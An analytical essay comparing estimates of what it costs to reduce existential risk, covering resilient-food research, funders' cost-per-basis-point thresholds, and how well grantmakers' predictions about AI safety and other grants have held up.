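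Buhl estimated the existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.18%. She guessed that pilots would cost $10 million to $100 million, have a 15% to 60% chance of succeeding, and, if successful, remove 5% to 30% of the risk from nuclear winter. The midpoints of these ranges imply about $50 million per basis point, a fifth of her published figure. Her method probably explains the gap. Her spreadsheet produced a different result each time she refreshed it, sometimes a negative one, so she took the median of eleven positive results. Each result was probably an average pushed up by a few draws with tiny benefits.

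She judged ALLFED to be about 100 times more optimistic than she was. The midpoint of the survey model's range works out at about $1.6 million per basis point, just below the bottom of her interval. (In their reply to Bates, the authors gave an even more favourable median of 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per dollar but converted it to 500 basis points per billion dollars. The correct conversion is 2,000.)

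Most of the disagreement comes from one input, the loss of humanity's potential in a full-scale nuclear war. ALLFED's range is 1% to 90%, while Buhl's is 0.12% to 2%, about 20 times lower at the midpoint. She also thought ALLFED was two to five times more optimistic about what projects like this could achieve. Together, these two differences account for a factor of 40 to 100.

ALLFED's midpoint for AI safety, $2.2 million per microprobability, equals $220 million per basis point, which is close to Buhl's $260 million for resilient food. Replacing ALLFED's food estimate with hers therefore makes the two causes about equally cost-effective. Sempere reached a similar conclusion with different inputs. Neither result is precise, but both suggest that ALLFED's confident ranking depends on its optimism about its own field.

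### Lost potential, extinction and deaths

Some of Buhl's disagreement with ALLFED may come from considering different outcomes. ALLFED asked its survey respondents how much a nuclear war would reduce "the potential of humanity", which could happen through extinction, a civilization that never recovers, a world dictatorship, or worse values that later become permanent. Buhl looked mainly at whether famine would lead to collapse. She suspected that the respondents had considered all the effects of a war, including many that food could not prevent.

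People can survive a war that permanently damages humanity's prospects, so a 42% loss of potential does not mean a 42% chance that everyone dies. The conversion rate of 800,000 present lives per basis point, which would turn the survey model's $1.6 million into $2 per life, is valid only for extinction.

Preventing food shortages can even count as beneficial when measured by deaths averted but harmful when measured by long-term effects. A commenter on Buhl's post estimated the long-term effects country by country and found that they were harmful on average in 59 of 145 countries. The estimates rest on the contentious assumption, which the commenter called very uncertain, that the future goes worse if countries with poor social and economic indicators gain influence.

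The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which compares charitable causes, does estimate deaths averted. In *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (2024), it estimated that about $1 million of policy advocacy would avert 6,000 deaths, at $167 each, making it around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell charity. Denkenberger's figure of about $170 comes from dividing GiveWell's $5,000 per life by 30.

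This result supports food preparedness in general more than it supports ALLFED's long-term ranking. CEARCH expected most of the risk to come from volcanoes, and much of the harm to come from mild or moderate cooling, where governments could help by keeping trade open and diverting animal feed to people. It recommended that additional money go to advocacy for such policies before research into new foods. ALLFED answered that advocacy needs to be backed by research, and that CEARCH had underestimated the probability and severity of nuclear war.

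CEARCH reran the cooling model in response. Counting only wars with more than 1,000 detonations raised the cooling at the 75th percentile from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. An assumption of much more soot raised it to 3°C. The estimate therefore depends more on how much smoke burning cities produce than on how many weapons explode, and experts disagree about the smoke.

Cost-effectiveness estimates also depend on how expert opinions are combined. CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated that a pilot study of one resilient food would be 14 times as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity. A commenter recombined the report's three probabilities of nuclear winter using a geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very low estimates, and the multiple fell to 2.5.

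### The 2026 exchange

In 2026 Denkenberger discussed these estimates with the maker of Impact List, a ranking of donors by lives saved, who had used AI models to assess ALLFED. According to the AI models' analysis, the papers' estimates for the next dollar spent were out of date because ALLFED had since spent more money. Denkenberger agreed, but said this was why the papers had also considered spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

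On the other hand, he said, AI might arrive sooner than the papers assumed, but the world would spend far more than $3 billion on AI safety. He added that the annual risk of nuclear war had risen since the invasion of Ukraine, though advanced AI might leave fewer years in which that risk mattered. Overall, he thought the comparison had not changed much.

Denkenberger is surely right about the $3 billion. Coefficient Giving alone is on course to commit about half of that between 2024 and 2026. Under logarithmic returns, total spending of $30 billion would make the marginal dollar for AI safety worth a tenth as much as it would be at $3 billion. But raising the AI risk from the papers' 5% to 25% would make that dollar worth five times as much, and halving the years in which food preparations matter would halve their value. Together, these illustrative changes leave the comparison roughly unchanged.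 Denkenberger's conclusion was a judgement, and he did not run the model again.

He also noted "pretty good agreement" between his $2.5 million per microprobability and the $1.2 million that Impact List used for AI safety. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure because the 2022 paper's range spans a factor of 500 and the two figures are for different levels of spending at different times.

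The exchange also covered how many years of healthy life to count for each life saved. The AI models had used 80, whereas Denkenberger thought GiveWell used about 30 to 37. CEARCH's totals imply 40, so using 80 would double its cost per life saved to about $333.

When Impact List added a long-term estimate for ALLFED, it started from Buhl's figure of $2.6 million per microprobability. It assumed that a donation to a resilient-food organization would achieve a third as much per dollar as her pilots, which raised the cost to about $7.8 million. Denkenberger argued that the adjustment should instead lower the cost, because ALLFED had received little money and was now planning much cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. Even without any adjustment, Buhl's figure is about twice Impact List's cost for AI safety.

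## The price funders would pay to cut existential risk

Buhl's estimate of $260 million per basis point is a good price only if a funder can't buy the same reduction for less elsewhere. In its "last dollar" project, Open Philanthropy tried to find out how much good its own money could do. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, described the project in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*.

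### The last dollar

A funder that makes its best grants first gets the least good out of the last dollar it spends. Any dollar it spends today is one it won't have at the end, so it should make every grant that does more good than its last dollar would, and save the rest. Take an invented funder with $1 billion and four projects to choose from:

| Project | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per basis point |
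|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | $100 million | 4 basis points | $25 million |
| Training programme | $300 million | 3 basis points | $100 million |
| Policy campaign | $600 million | 2 basis points | $300 million |
| Vaccine stockpile | $2 billion | 1 basis point | $2 billion |

The first three projects use up the $1 billion. The last dollar goes to the policy campaign, so the funding bar is $300 million per basis point. With only $400 million, the bar would fall to $100 million. With $3 billion, the funder could also afford the stockpile and the bar would rise to $2 billion, although the lives at stake are worth the same in all three cases.

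Cotra had no such list for existential risk. She looked instead for a single project that could absorb nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money without steeply diminishing returns. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, can do this in global health. She wanted the "GiveDirectly of longtermism". Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a priority. The AI safety field was too small to absorb that much money, so she chose biosecurity, where research is expensive and many scientists already work.

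The project would cut the time needed to start rolling out a vaccine or antiviral against a new pathogen from between several months and a year to a few weeks. It would fund stockpiles, vaccines against whole families of viruses, and tools that detect and sequence a virus on the spot. Cotra assumed the world would develop these abilities eventually, so the money would only bring them forward. If they arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit would be avoiding some fraction of one year's existential risk from pathogens. For example, if that risk were 0.02% a year and fast responses removed half of it, having them a year early would reduce existential risk by one basis point.

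She estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. She thought this was good "in some sort of cosmic sense", since $200 trillion is less than two years of the world's economic output. Counting only people now alive, it is $25,000 per life, five times the cost of saving one with bed nets. It compares better with cash transfers. Coefficient Giving cites GiveWell's belief that its top charities with room for more money are 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. If those charities save a life for $5,000, it would take $25,000 to $75,000 in cash transfers to do as much good.

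Cotra meant the estimate to be conservative. Open Philanthropy expected to spread its money over several causes and thought AI work was more cost-effective than this project. She mainly wanted to know whether the funder could spend all its money reasonably on existential risk if it had to. The answer did not change the funder's immediate plans, because it was already struggling to find enough good grantees. She had just started a separate estimate for AI, based on about ten projects that could each take a tenth of the money.

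A minimum estimate of how much good a funder's last dollar will do sets the most it should pay for risk reduction. If Open Philanthropy could always buy a basis point of risk reduction for $20 billion, it should refuse anything more expensive. It should not necessarily accept a project at $15 billion per basis point, because better projects may use up the budget first. NunoSempere puts the funder's wealth at the time at around $10 billion, which would have bought half a basis point at Cotra's price of $20 billion.

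### How readers used the figure

In November 2021, Linchuan Zhang asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, how much donors should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Zhang's own answer was $100 million to $1 billion. Zhang took Cotra's $20 billion figure as a funding threshold, which seemed impossible to reconcile with that range or with what Open Philanthropy was actually funding. Another participant explained that the figure was for pathogen research and that Cotra considered AI work more cost-effective.

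The confusion continued when a commenter on a 2023 post described the figure as a "conservative cost-effectiveness bar for Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants", while correctly noting that it came from pathogen research. When Bates complained that ALLFED's paper had not tied its AI model to the results that persuade people to fund AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they would have used the last-dollar figure if it had been available. They said their own work was about 10,000 times as cost-effective, which would be 40,000 times with their unit conversion corrected. However large the multiple, a donor can learn very little about how resilient food compares with AI safety from a comparison with a fallback project in biosecurity.

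### Bars set by judgement

Zhang gave a funding rule for each price in the range. A project at $100 million per basis point deserved funding if the estimate was resilient, and an urgent one might deserve it at $300 million. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding but favoured more research and some seed money. Far above $10 billion, Zhang opposed funding altogether. Zhang derived the top figure by working backwards from a project that people had recently come to see as worth funding, then adjusting for personal optimism and for money that might arrive later. Zhang declined to name the project, so others could not check the starting point.

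In 2022 Buhl's team at Rethink Priorities used two bars: $500 million per basis point, which her resilient-food pilots met, and a stricter $100 million. Both fall within Zhang's range, but they are probably not independent evidence, because Zhang had named Rethink Priorities as an organization that could use the answer. By the time Buhl's estimate appeared, available funding had changed so much that she thought the bar was probably out of date.

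In July 2023 SoGive, which advises donors, tried to derive a cost-effectiveness bar for reducing existential risk. Ericson, its lead researcher, started from the £5,000 that SoGive considers a very good price for saving a life. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, this gives £4 billion per basis point of risk reduced. Counting every being that might live in the future gives up to £2.5 × 10<sup>55</sup>, while all the money in the world comes to perhaps £10<sup>14</sup>. A bar that high would be useless for choosing between projects, because nearly every serious one would pass.

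Ericson therefore collected other people's figures, many of them from replies to Zhang, and took the median. This figure, $1 billion (£750 million), became a tentative "Longtermist Gold Standard". The inputs were weak. William Kiely had reached his range of $34 million to $340 million by what he called "a wrong method (writing the bottom line first)". He assumed that grants from one fund were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants and calculated the price this implied. Most contributors had probably also seen Zhang's range before giving their own figures. Zhang had called the numbers off-the-cuff in 2022 and worried that too many people would build on them.

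One contributor, Simon Skade, did estimate the marginal cost. He guessed that existential risk over the next century was 10%. He guessed it would rise to 10.13% if the people working to reduce it lost $2 billion of an assumed $50 billion, and to 17% if they lost all of it. Losing the first $2 billion would therefore add 13 basis points of risk, which works out to $154 million per basis point. The average over the whole $50 billion is $71 million per basis point. The inputs are guesses, but a funder deciding on its next grant needs the marginal figure of $154 million.

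A reader of Ericson's post asked why donors needed a threshold when they could fund the best projects until the money ran out. Ericson answered that a donor with a threshold can save money in a year when no project meets it. That is a good reason to have one, but the donor still needs estimates for real projects to know where to set it. Ericson acknowledged that few projects publish such estimates and suggested applying the threshold to whole categories of work.

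### Sempere's thresholds

The 2026 essay by NunoSempere contains a model that he had built for SoGive some years earlier. His own reply to Zhang had been upwards of $70 billion per basis point, calculated from what donors pay to save lives in poor countries. The essay treats this as an answer to the wrong question for a donor choosing among existential risk projects, and gives three thresholds instead:

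| Threshold | Median per basis point | Mean per basis point | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum willingness to pay | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | Fund enthusiastically if cheaper |
| AI safety benchmark | $26.7 million | $94 billion | Fund if cheaper |
| Maximum willingness to pay | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | Reject if more expensive |

He calculated the minimum by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk, 7% to 30%. A funder with $7 billion that faces a 14% risk, or 1,400 basis points, would have a threshold of $5 million per basis point. If it accepts every project at or below that price, it can't run out of money, because there are only 1,400 basis points to buy, so it never has to reject such a project to save money for a better one. But the threshold rises in proportion to the money available, and the funds have grown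 since he built the model. With ten times as much money, the threshold would be about $54 million.

The maximum comes from an imagined "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces existential risk from 100% to zero. He concedes that this limit on what humanity could spend does not strictly apply to a small donor, but thinks a project that costs more per basis point is probably grossly inefficient. Cotra's $20 billion is above this threshold's median but within its range of $400 million to $23 billion.

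The starting risk of 100% keeps this maximum low. If the same effort eliminated a 10% risk, each basis point would cost ten times as much, about $32 billion at the median. The maximum is also an average over the whole effort, and the last basis points would presumably cost far more than the first.

For the benchmark, he estimated the AI safety community's total cost and divided it by the risk the community has removed. He assumed 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year, with careers of three to seven years so far. He also assumed that together they had removed 0.01 to 2 percentage points of existential risk, and justified this range only by saying that the true number was surely not negligible and surely below 5 points. SoGive suspected that the community was smaller, its careers shorter and its effect larger, each of which would lower the cost of removing a basis point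 of risk. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

He also considered whether the community had done harm. People connected to it helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its warnings about powerful AI may have attracted investors who cared less about safety. The benchmark counts only the benefits, on the grounds that technical research is relatively harmless. He thought MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, was probably at least as cost-effective as the community's average. But if a new billionaire funded all the plausible technical research, the benchmark would no longer describe an opportunity open to other donors.

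### A mean of $94 billion

The mean of the benchmark is about 3,500 times its median. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the field has spent $1 billion and three outcomes are equally likely:

| Risk removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| 100 basis points | $10 million |
| 10 basis points | $100 million |
| 0.001 basis points | $1 trillion |

The median cost per basis point is $100 million, but the mean is $333 billion, nearly all of it from the case in which the field achieved almost nothing. If the field had reduced risk by a millionth of a basis point in that case instead of a thousandth, the mean would be a thousand times higher, though donors would hardly be worse off. A donor who wants to reduce risk as much as possible on average should instead divide the $1 billion by the average reduction, about 37 basis points, which gives $27 million per basis point.

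The model also gives the average reduction per dollar, which is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or $7.4 million per basis point. The same simulation therefore gives three prices. At $94 billion, AI safety would be far too expensive to fund even by the most lenient threshold. At $26.7 million it would be an ordinary good investment, and at $7.4 million it would nearly qualify for enthusiastic funding.

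The $94 billion figure is probably unstable. NunoSempere writes that he often uses beta distributions for probabilities, and his published results match one fitted to the range of 0.01% to 2%. This distribution puts so much weight near zero that the average cost per basis point is infinite. If he used it, the simulation's mean depends on how close to zero its smallest draw fell, and running it again could give a very different answer. The $7.4 million figure is finite, but it depends heavily on draws in which a small community removed a lot of risk.

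### What a basis point is worth

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, meaning that a group of people would together pay that much to avoid risks that add up to one expected death. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Avoiding a risk of one basis point (0.01%) is worth $1,000 per person, or roughly $340 billion across the US population, even without counting future generations.

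Jones, an economist at Stanford, does not recommend paying that much regardless of results. He multiplies what people would pay by how well the spending works. If s is the share of national income to spend, then

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With η at 0.01, δ at 1% and V at 180, the right side is 1.8%, so the country should spend just under 1.8% of its income.

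Jones's full model assumes that AI poses a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When Jones varied the inputs across 10 million simulations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them. If spending is five times less effective than the main model assumes, the optimal amount falls from 15.8% to zero, even though the value placed on lives is unchanged.

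The main recommendation in this January 2025 draft, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, would cost each American about $134,000 for a benefit worth about $33,000. That benefit is a reduction of a third of a percentage point in their risk of death, according to the model, valued at $10 million per life. The draft seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count ten years of spending as the loss of only one. If all ten years are counted, the optimal spending under the same formula is zero.

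The case for spending more may still be right, because Jones assumed that safety is very expensive. In his model, spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, reduces existential risk by 25 basis points, at more than $1 trillion each. Estimates from funders and their advisers run from a few million dollars to $20 billion per basis point. If any of these estimates is roughly right, the US government could buy a one-basis-point reduction for far less than the $340 billion it is worth to Americans alone. In the published version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of his scenarios, whereas the draft called it optimal.

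The most a private funder should pay to reduce existential risk depends instead on how fast the price rises as it spends. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives a rough illustration in which removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion and removing the next might cost more than $100 billion. Those prices work out to $100 million and more than $1 billion per basis point. A funder with $10 billion should not pay the higher price while the lower one is still available.

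Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, required its global health grants to do at least as much good as cash transfers, which it valued at 100 times their cost. It decided to raise the requirement to about 1,000 times a grant's cost when GiveWell kept finding more and larger opportunities that beat cash.

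## How funders' predictions about their own grants turned out

A funding bar is useful only if a funder's staff can tell beforehand which grants will meet it. Nobody can check a forecast made in basis points, but grantmakers also make smaller forecasts, such as whether a grantee will hire two researchers or publish three papers. Open Philanthropy has checked how hundreds of these turned out.

### Open Philanthropy's 743 scored predictions

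When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they explain why on a form with an optional table for predictions, each with a probability and a date. Once the date has passed, or the grant comes up for renewal, the person who made the prediction usually marks it true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports the results up to March 2022. Staff had made 2,850 predictions, about one for every $1 million granted, on subjects including vaccine trials and cage-free eggs. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had marked 382 true and 361 false.

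| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Calibration was good except in the last row, where only five of eight near-certain events happened. Prieto advised the typical forecaster to lower predictions that feel "almost certain". That is probably right, although eight predictions is a small sample. If staff had been right to be 95% sure, there would have been a less than 1% chance of three or more misses out of eight, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But if two of the three missed events had happened, the row would have risen to 88% and the finding would have disappeared. One reader of the review suggested that staff who want a grant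 approved may inflate their confidence.

### Well calibrated, with low resolution

The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.250 that staff would have got by answering 50% every time. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides from a workshop that June, splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

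The first two parts are calculated by grouping the predictions by stated probability, as in the table. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its predictions that came true. It was 0.004, which means a typical gap of about 6 percentage points. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, which was 51%. Outcome variance depends only on the overall share (0.51 × 0.49) and measures how hard the events would be to predict for someone who knew only that share.

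Resolution could have been anything from zero to 0.250, so 0.037 is low. A forecaster would score about the same by sorting events into two equal piles, "likely" and "unlikely", if 69% of the first pile and 31% of the second then happened. Nearly two-thirds of the staff's predictions fell between 40% and 80%, and even the most confident group of predictions in that range came true only 69% of the time. A funder can use these forecasts to estimate roughly how many of its grantees will reach their milestones, but they are much less useful for predicting which ones will.

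Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, thought people could become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas better resolution requires gathering information about each question. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto was unsure whether spending longer would be worth it. The slides show no visible improvement in staff forecasts over time. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a research forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. These scores are only loosely comparable with the staff's because those forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers.

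Long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones, but only 13% of all predictions were for dates four or more years away. Prieto also suspected that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed especially hard.

### What the score leaves out

Staff chose their own questions and usually scored their own answers, so they could have favoured easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. In the slides, Prieto admits to being "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people aim at it. Some outcomes also depended on Open Philanthropy's own opinion, such as the review's example of an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant.

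Another 487 predictions were overdue, mostly because they belonged to active grants that staff might renew. Staff had looked at a further 115 without reaching an answer, for instance because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. Together these make up 45% of the predictions that had come due. The overdue predictions would need an average Brier score of about 0.30, distinctly worse than guessing, to erase the advantage over chance. The overall result would therefore probably hold if they were scored, but the size of the advantage might change.

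The bigger problem for AI safety is that the review pools all of Open Philanthropy's programmes. A quarter of the programme areas scored no better than chance, but the review does not name them, so the AI grants could be among the best or worst predicted. In June 2026, the copy of Prieto's review on Coefficient Giving's website still had the March 2022 figures and no separate score for AI. Another 1,448 predictions had not yet come due in 2022. Most will have come due since, so the funder probably has the data for a much larger update and an AI breakdown.

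A breakdown would still leave most of an impact estimate untested. Suppose a funder's estimate assumes a 95% chance that a project gets built, when such projects get built 63% of the time. Correcting this lowers the estimate by a third, but reasonable people's guesses about how much the project would reduce risk can differ a hundredfold. Prieto makes a related point that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability does not indicate its importance. A forecaster can predict hires and office openings well and miss the one result that justified the grant. The slides suggest that staff might do better to spend less time on predictions about single grants and more on broad questions of strategy.

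### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the donor platform EA Funds, mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects, and in its later years concentrated on AI risk. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of 23 grants from two early rounds, at least two years after the fund made them:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
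|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% and found it "intuitively disappointing", though he thought it might be about right for a fund that accepts many failures in return for a few big successes. His table supports a higher figure, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, or 65% of the 17 he could judge. The six he could not judge had received more money than any other group. He had relied on brief online searches, and when he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

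When a reader asked whose expectations the ratings referred to, Sempere answered that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund had given for it, or something about as valuable. On that reading, the table is a rough test of the fund's calibration, and the fund did well because six grants beat expectations and six fell short.

The ratings are much less informative about how much good the fund did. One commenter noted that a single grant could account for 99% of the impact, and that it could even be one that had disappointed. Another commenter's reaction was the opposite of Sempere's: the record was so positive that the fund must be taking too few risks. Settling this would require estimating how much each success was worth.

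Sempere published two of his ratings in detail. One was for the fund's $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had been averaging about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain. Sempere kept most of the other ratings private because they were speculative and might hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, so outsiders could not check them.

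### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate effectively, examined the fund in 2023 as part of a project to decide which grantmakers to rely on. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it recommended the fund as top-rated because the fund had good applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, plenty of room for more money and no clearly better alternative. It also found that the fund needed to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster.

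This assessed how the fund worked more than what its grants had achieved. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that a similar fund, which Giving What We Can had helped to create, was hard to assess because experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm and have no widely agreed measures of success. Townsend could not say whether a donor's next dollar would do more good at Longview or at the Long-Term Future Fund, so Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split its own fund's money equally between them.

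The Longview report contains one small test of predictions. Longview had forecast several results for a grantee but had not comprehensively checked the forecasts. Townsend checked them against public information and found that the grantee performed at or above expectations. But forecasts were optional at Longview, and it verified them only when it renewed a grant. That probably skews the sample towards successes, since a funder has less reason to renew a grant that failed.

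In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved a $100,000 grant for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. The game had not appeared by 2024, when a forum post, *Review of past grants*, criticized the grant. The fund manager who had assessed it agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, but said that most early-stage projects fail and that good opportunities had been scarce when the fund approved it. He also told donors not to expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's from funders concerned with the long-term future, saying that "such analysis does not exist".

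Even a finished game's effect is hard to judge. Commenters in the discussion brought up an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had over 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter saw practically no traceable effect on AI safety, but the fund manager knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from the game and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000.

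Another commenter found in 2022 that EA Funds had never published an assessment of its past grants, despite receiving roughly $50 million in donations. Someone at the fund replied that it had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. One proposal was to spend 2% of the money on an outside evaluator and to label the risky grants in advance, so that nobody could pick out the successes later. For a fund granting $1 million a year, 2% of three years' grants would pay for a $60,000 review, which seems cheap for what donors would learn.

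The fund closed in August 2026. Its managers chose not to pass its name to a new team because, according to *Closing the LTFF*, its track record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and the successor should earn its own. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page also says that the 2023 evaluation does not carry over. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organization approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Donors choosing an AI safety fund at the end of 2026 therefore have less evaluated evidence to use than they did in 2023.

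### Manifund's returns on early grants

Manifund, a funding platform, gives individuals budgets to grant as they see fit, a practice it calls regranting. In 2026 it reviewed its AI safety regrants since 2023 while raising money for another round. It expressed two of the results as returns on investment.

In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund estimates that its "stake" grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting. This estimate treats Manifund as if it owned nearly 5% of the $160 million grant.

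The second is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Regrantors gave it $335,000 in 2023, after it had raised $2 million elsewhere. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, which "would imply a ~10x impact ROI" (return on investment). Manifund does not show the calculation, but dividing $20 million by the $2 million to $2.3 million of early funding gives 9 to 10.

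Even as a financial return, this is incomplete, because the size of a funding round does not determine a company's value. The round is estimated at $20 million. If that bought a fifth of Apollo, the company would be worth $100 million; if it bought two-fifths, $50 million.

Even a proper valuation would be a poor measure of safety impact, because investors pay for expected profits, and a company can make money from testing AI models whether or not the tests prevent a catastrophe. Useful work can also earn nothing. Manifund lists among its best grants $190,000 for a set of questions that became the standard test of whether researchers have removed dangerous knowledge from an AI model. The questions have no investors, so their return by this measure would be zero. A $7,200 grant that paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness would have returned about 280-fold, because the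 organization he founded a year later has raised more than $2 million.

The Timaeus figure is better evidence, since the later money came from a funder trying to reduce the same risks, and its staff presumably thought the group's work was good. But a large grant is still a cost that the work has to justify. Part of any such multiple also comes from growth in the field's total funding. Coefficient Giving's annual AI safety commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a group that only kept its share of them would appear to have returned 6x.

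Manifund argues that a few big successes can prove the programme's value because they are supposed to make up for all the failures. This argument would be sound if the $7.6 million measured good done and no other grant did harm. Manifund also has to show that the successes depended on its money. The case is fairly strong for Timaeus, because Manifund provided its initial funding. It is weaker for Apollo, and Manifund itself calls that grant less exciting because of the $2 million that came before.

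### Forecasts with and without the money

Open Philanthropy's staff predicted what would happen if it made a grant, but not what would happen if it didn't. In August 2026 an employee of FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, used the tool to make both kinds of prediction for 18 AI safety proposals seeking funding. The employee disclosed working for FutureSearch. The results were free to read but also advertised the tool.

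FutureSearch's tool estimated a project's chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the sum requested or all of it. Other donors could still step in if this one gave nothing. The difference between two of these estimates is the predicted effect of the donor's choice. The success rate of funded projects doesn't measure that effect, because donors choose projects that look promising, and those would succeed more often even if the money did nothing.

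A project would count as successful if, by the end of 2028, a named outsider had taken a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. The exact test differed by project. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, needed 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States to appear on its campaign statements. The tool estimated the chance of this at 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. By these estimates, the first $250,000 adds 6 percentage points per $100,000, while the remaining $750,000 adds about 2.

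ControlAI had the largest gain of the 18, but it was also asking for a lot of money. Dividing by the sum requested changes the order:

| Proposal | Sum requested | Chance without it | Chance with it | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |

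AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, ranks first of all 18 on this measure, but that does not make it the best use of money. Its test was whether recognized safety organizations would adopt two of the camp's outputs, and nobody knows how many such adoptions would be as valuable as 250 parliamentarians. The employee warned against reading the original table as a ranking for the same reason. The row for Timaeus also shows that a group's next grant can matter much less than its first.

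The tool read an average of 39 web pages per proposal and did not contact the applicants. At the end of 2028, anyone will be able to score its forecasts for the funding levels that actually occurred. The gains from funding will be much harder to check, because each project will have had only one level of funding. The forecasts imply about six successes in total if the donor funds none of the proposals, and eight or nine if the donor spends $15.8 million to fund them all. Luck could easily shift the total by two. To detect an average gain of this size reliably, donors would have to choose at random which projects to fund, with about 180 funded and 180 unfunded.

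## The Center for AI Safety's research-year model

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that estimated the impact of seven field-building programmes in one unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), and divided it by cost. FutureSearch's forecasts had no such common unit. The programmes range from a fellowship for high-school students to a social event at a machine learning conference. The Center commissioned the models and ran at least four of the seven programmes itself, so it was largely estimating the impact of its own work.

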